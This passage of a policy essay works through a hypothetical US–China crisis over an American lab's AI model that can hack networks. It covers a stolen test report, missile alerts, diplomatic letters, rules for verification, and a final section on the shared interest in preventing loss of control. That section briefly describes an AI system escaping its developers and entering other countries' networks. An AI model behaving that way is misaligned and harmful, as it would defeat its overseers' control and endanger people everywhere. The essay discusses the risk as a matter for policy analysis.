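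*4–8 March: Beijing deliberates.* Some questions Chinese leaders tend to ask would fit this case badly. Nobody trains such a model by accident, so they could not treat it as they treated the 2001 collision. Asking where it happened would not help much either, because a copy of the model could run in any large data centre.

Chinese leaders would also ask whether a third country was involved. Hu reported that in December 2026 Britain's cyber security agency called for faster changes to encryption on the same day as Washington did. If Britain similarly told its companies on 5 March to strengthen their networks, British officials would regard this as normal coordination between allies, but in the middle of a crisis Chinese leaders might suspect a joint plan.

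The hardest question would be whether the report was accurate. A military engineer might point out that a copy of a network is much easier to break into than the real one. The intelligence officers who stole the report would have a reason to stress its importance. If the agencies did not share what they knew, Xi might hear both opinions without learning why they differed. Meanwhile, the Americans would have heard almost nothing for five days.

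On 9 March, an American newspaper reports the theft. The White House says China steals because it is behind. China's Foreign Ministry accuses Washington of seeking hegemony and calls for international rules.

Beijing has given similar answers before. In September 2026, the ministry dismissed American claims that six Chinese companies had copied American models, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). It also hit back when the head of Anthropic called on Washington to curb China's AI capabilities, ABC News reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

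In November, China replied to a British warning about AI-enabled Chinese hacking. Its spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Britain of politicising cyber security and using the issue to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). But she also called AI-related cyber risks a common challenge and asked for new rules under the United Nations.

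In the hypothetical crisis, Americans would probably hear the accusation and ignore the call for rules, although the call might be the closest Beijing was ready to come to an offer. Chinese leaders would take the White House's boast as proof that the stolen report was true.

On 12 March, Beijing raises the alert level of some of its missile forces. Its leaders see this as a way to protect weapons that a cyberattack might disable, but Washington sees it as a nuclear threat made during an argument over a stolen document. Johnston expects an adversary to regard a higher alert level as a dramatic change in China's restraint. American leaders have often answered what they saw as threats with threats of their own.

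The next day, a faulty pump causes the cooling system to fail at Alder's largest data centre, and the company has to shut the centre down. American officials who know about the sabotage proposal have been half expecting an attack, and they blame China. Chinese leaders think Washington is inventing a pretext. They might not even be sure that China wasn't responsible, since Chinese units have sometimes acted without authorisation.

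On 18 March, diplomats try to end the crisis with a letter modelled on the one from 2001. The United States says it regrets the alarm and will not use AI to interfere with any country's nuclear command. China returns its missile forces to normal. Neither government mentions the theft, and each tells its own public that it stood firm.

This could work as a way to back down. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the promise would have a partial precedent. But Alder cannot give its model back to anyone, the way China could return a crew and an aircraft in 2001. If Alder deleted the model, Beijing could not check for other copies, and Alder's engineers would still know how to build another.

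The American lead and the reason for Chinese fear would also outlast the crisis. According to a 2003 study by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which Johnston cites, the situation rarely returns to what it was before a crisis. That would be especially true here, because Alder's next model might be ready by the summer and would probably be better.

Washington could reduce the danger without giving up the model. If Alder reported the flaws it found to the equipment's manufacturers, everyone, including the Chinese, could repair them. This resembles the American approach to encryption in December 2026, when the NSA told people to replace the vulnerable systems. Disclosing flaws in Chinese military networks would be much harder, because American intelligence agencies would want to keep those for themselves.

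### If China were ahead

Chinese AI models already help researchers find encryption flaws. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an international competition to design new Chinese encryption standards. China published 119 proposals in September 2026 and invited researchers to test them. In two months, researchers in Finland and China compiled 556 security findings. They credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 of the weaknesses and rated 25 of those 63 critical.

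The purpose of the exercise was to find these flaws in experimental designs. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also told the designers about flaws its own model had found in three proposals. None of these findings is a secret weapon, but the same skills could produce a result that China preferred not to publish.

If a Chinese laboratory built Alder's model and American spies stole the test report, Washington would see a crisis immediately. Like Beijing, it would have trouble asking about a document it was not supposed to have, but it would probably still try to arrange a conversation between the presidents within days.

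American officials would also talk about blame. They would suspect the laboratory of copying an American model, because three US agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this in 2026. They could then argue that China had no right to the capability. Descriptions of crisis behaviour usually attribute this kind of argument from principle to China.

Beijing would have little reason to think there was a crisis. Chinese officials would probably describe the model as normal scientific progress and the American complaint as a smear. The Foreign Ministry might not know what a laboratory or the PLA had been testing, so its officials might sincerely not understand the complaint, though Washington would find that very hard to believe.

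American pressure could then turn the dispute into a matter of core interests. If Washington cut off more chips or sabotaged the laboratory, Beijing could say that the United States was attacking China's development. Chinese leaders would also have grounds to invoke core interests if the United States made the breakthrough, because that could threaten China's security.

One difference is that many Chinese companies publish their models, and Chen Yixin criticised foreign "closed-source ecosystems" in his September article. If the laboratory published its hacking model, China would lose its lead, because Americans could run the model too. Criminals in every country could also run it, and Beijing, like Alder, would be unable to take it back.

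The reversal suggests that some traits thought to be national depend on which country is ahead. The country that is ahead can stay calm and talk about procedures, while the one behind wants to know who allowed this to happen and what the other side will promise. Other traits would probably persist whichever country led. Chinese officials would still need permission before answering, and American leaders would still tend to combine an offer to talk with a threat.

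### Testing the three ground rules

The three ground rules that Chinese players proposed in simulations were meant for crises between armed forces and would need rewriting for a crisis over AI.

Under the rule that neither side may benefit at the other's expense, Beijing could say that Alder's model is itself such a benefit. Washington could reply that Chinese inspectors would learn how the model works, which would benefit China. A narrower rule would have a better chance. Washington could promise not to hurry the model into military use during the crisis, and Beijing could promise not to steal it.

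Governments can give full notice before military exercises, alerts and perhaps the transfer of a model to the armed forces, but not before a discovery, because engineers do not know what a model can do until they have tested it. Giving notice is also incompatible with covert sabotage, which works only when the victim has no warning.

The ban on lasting changes on the ground is the hardest rule to apply, because every new model is a lasting change. To follow it strictly, the leading country would have to stop training new models until the crisis ended. The other country would have to stop too, or it would catch up in the meantime, and neither could easily check whether the other had stopped.

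### What ships and aircraft cannot teach

An AI breakthrough would be harder to verify than the basic facts of the 2001 crisis, when everyone knew that the damaged aircraft was on a runway on Hainan. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what the computers inside are doing. Inspectors would need access to records and software that the company would not want a rival to see. Beijing would therefore have to take much of what Washington said on trust, which is what Chinese leaders are least willing to give in a crisis.

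Alder also differs from a navy ship because it belongs to its shareholders rather than a government. In 2026 the US government tested new models under a voluntary programme, although a senior NSA official wanted access to all of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). If a president promised Beijing that Alder would stop, the company might not agree.

Beijing might not believe that an American company could disagree with its government. It would have some reason for doubt, because Washington has more influence over the companies than its public rules suggest. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an Axios report that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the NSA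 was considering tighter restrictions. These would make an American promise easier to keep, but also make it harder for Washington to say that a company had acted on its own.

A crisis over AI would involve no territorial claim, which should make China less likely to use coercion. In the crises Kai He studied, China chose coercion much less often when no territory was in dispute. The exception was the embassy bombing, which Chinese leaders believed was deliberate and connected to a wider American threat. They would probably see an American AI breakthrough in much the same way.

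The limits of a dispute are also harder to see when it isn't about territory. If ships stop a fixed distance from a reef, both sides can see that they have stopped. Governments have no agreed measure of an AI model's capability, so neither side could easily show that it had stopped at a certain level and would go no further.

### The common interest in keeping control

Both governments have reason to fear an AI system that its own developers cannot stop, since it might enter any country's networks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one country loses control of its AI, every country is at risk. Martin reports that China's internet regulator also identifies "loss of control" as a core risk, in a framework published the day after Chen's article. The framework is guidance and not law.

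This gives each government a reason to want the other's engineers to be good at safety. Washington could explain to Beijing how Alder keeps its model away from the internet, and a Chinese laboratory could copy the method without learning how to build the model. The two governments could also agree never to test such systems on live nuclear command networks. Both would have good reason to keep that promise, because it would restrict them little and a breach would do them both great harm.

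It is less clear that the common interest would persuade either country to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones, and endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A Chinese laboratory could make the same argument about the Americans. Each side could believe that a pause by everyone would be safer and still refuse to pause alone.

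The common interest would also do little to calm the crisis over Alder, because Chinese leaders in that case are worried that the Americans will control the model well and use it against China, not that they will lose control of it. Evidence that Alder had made the model more obedient might even alarm them. They would want to know what orders Washington intended to give it, and they could not learn that from improvements in safety research.
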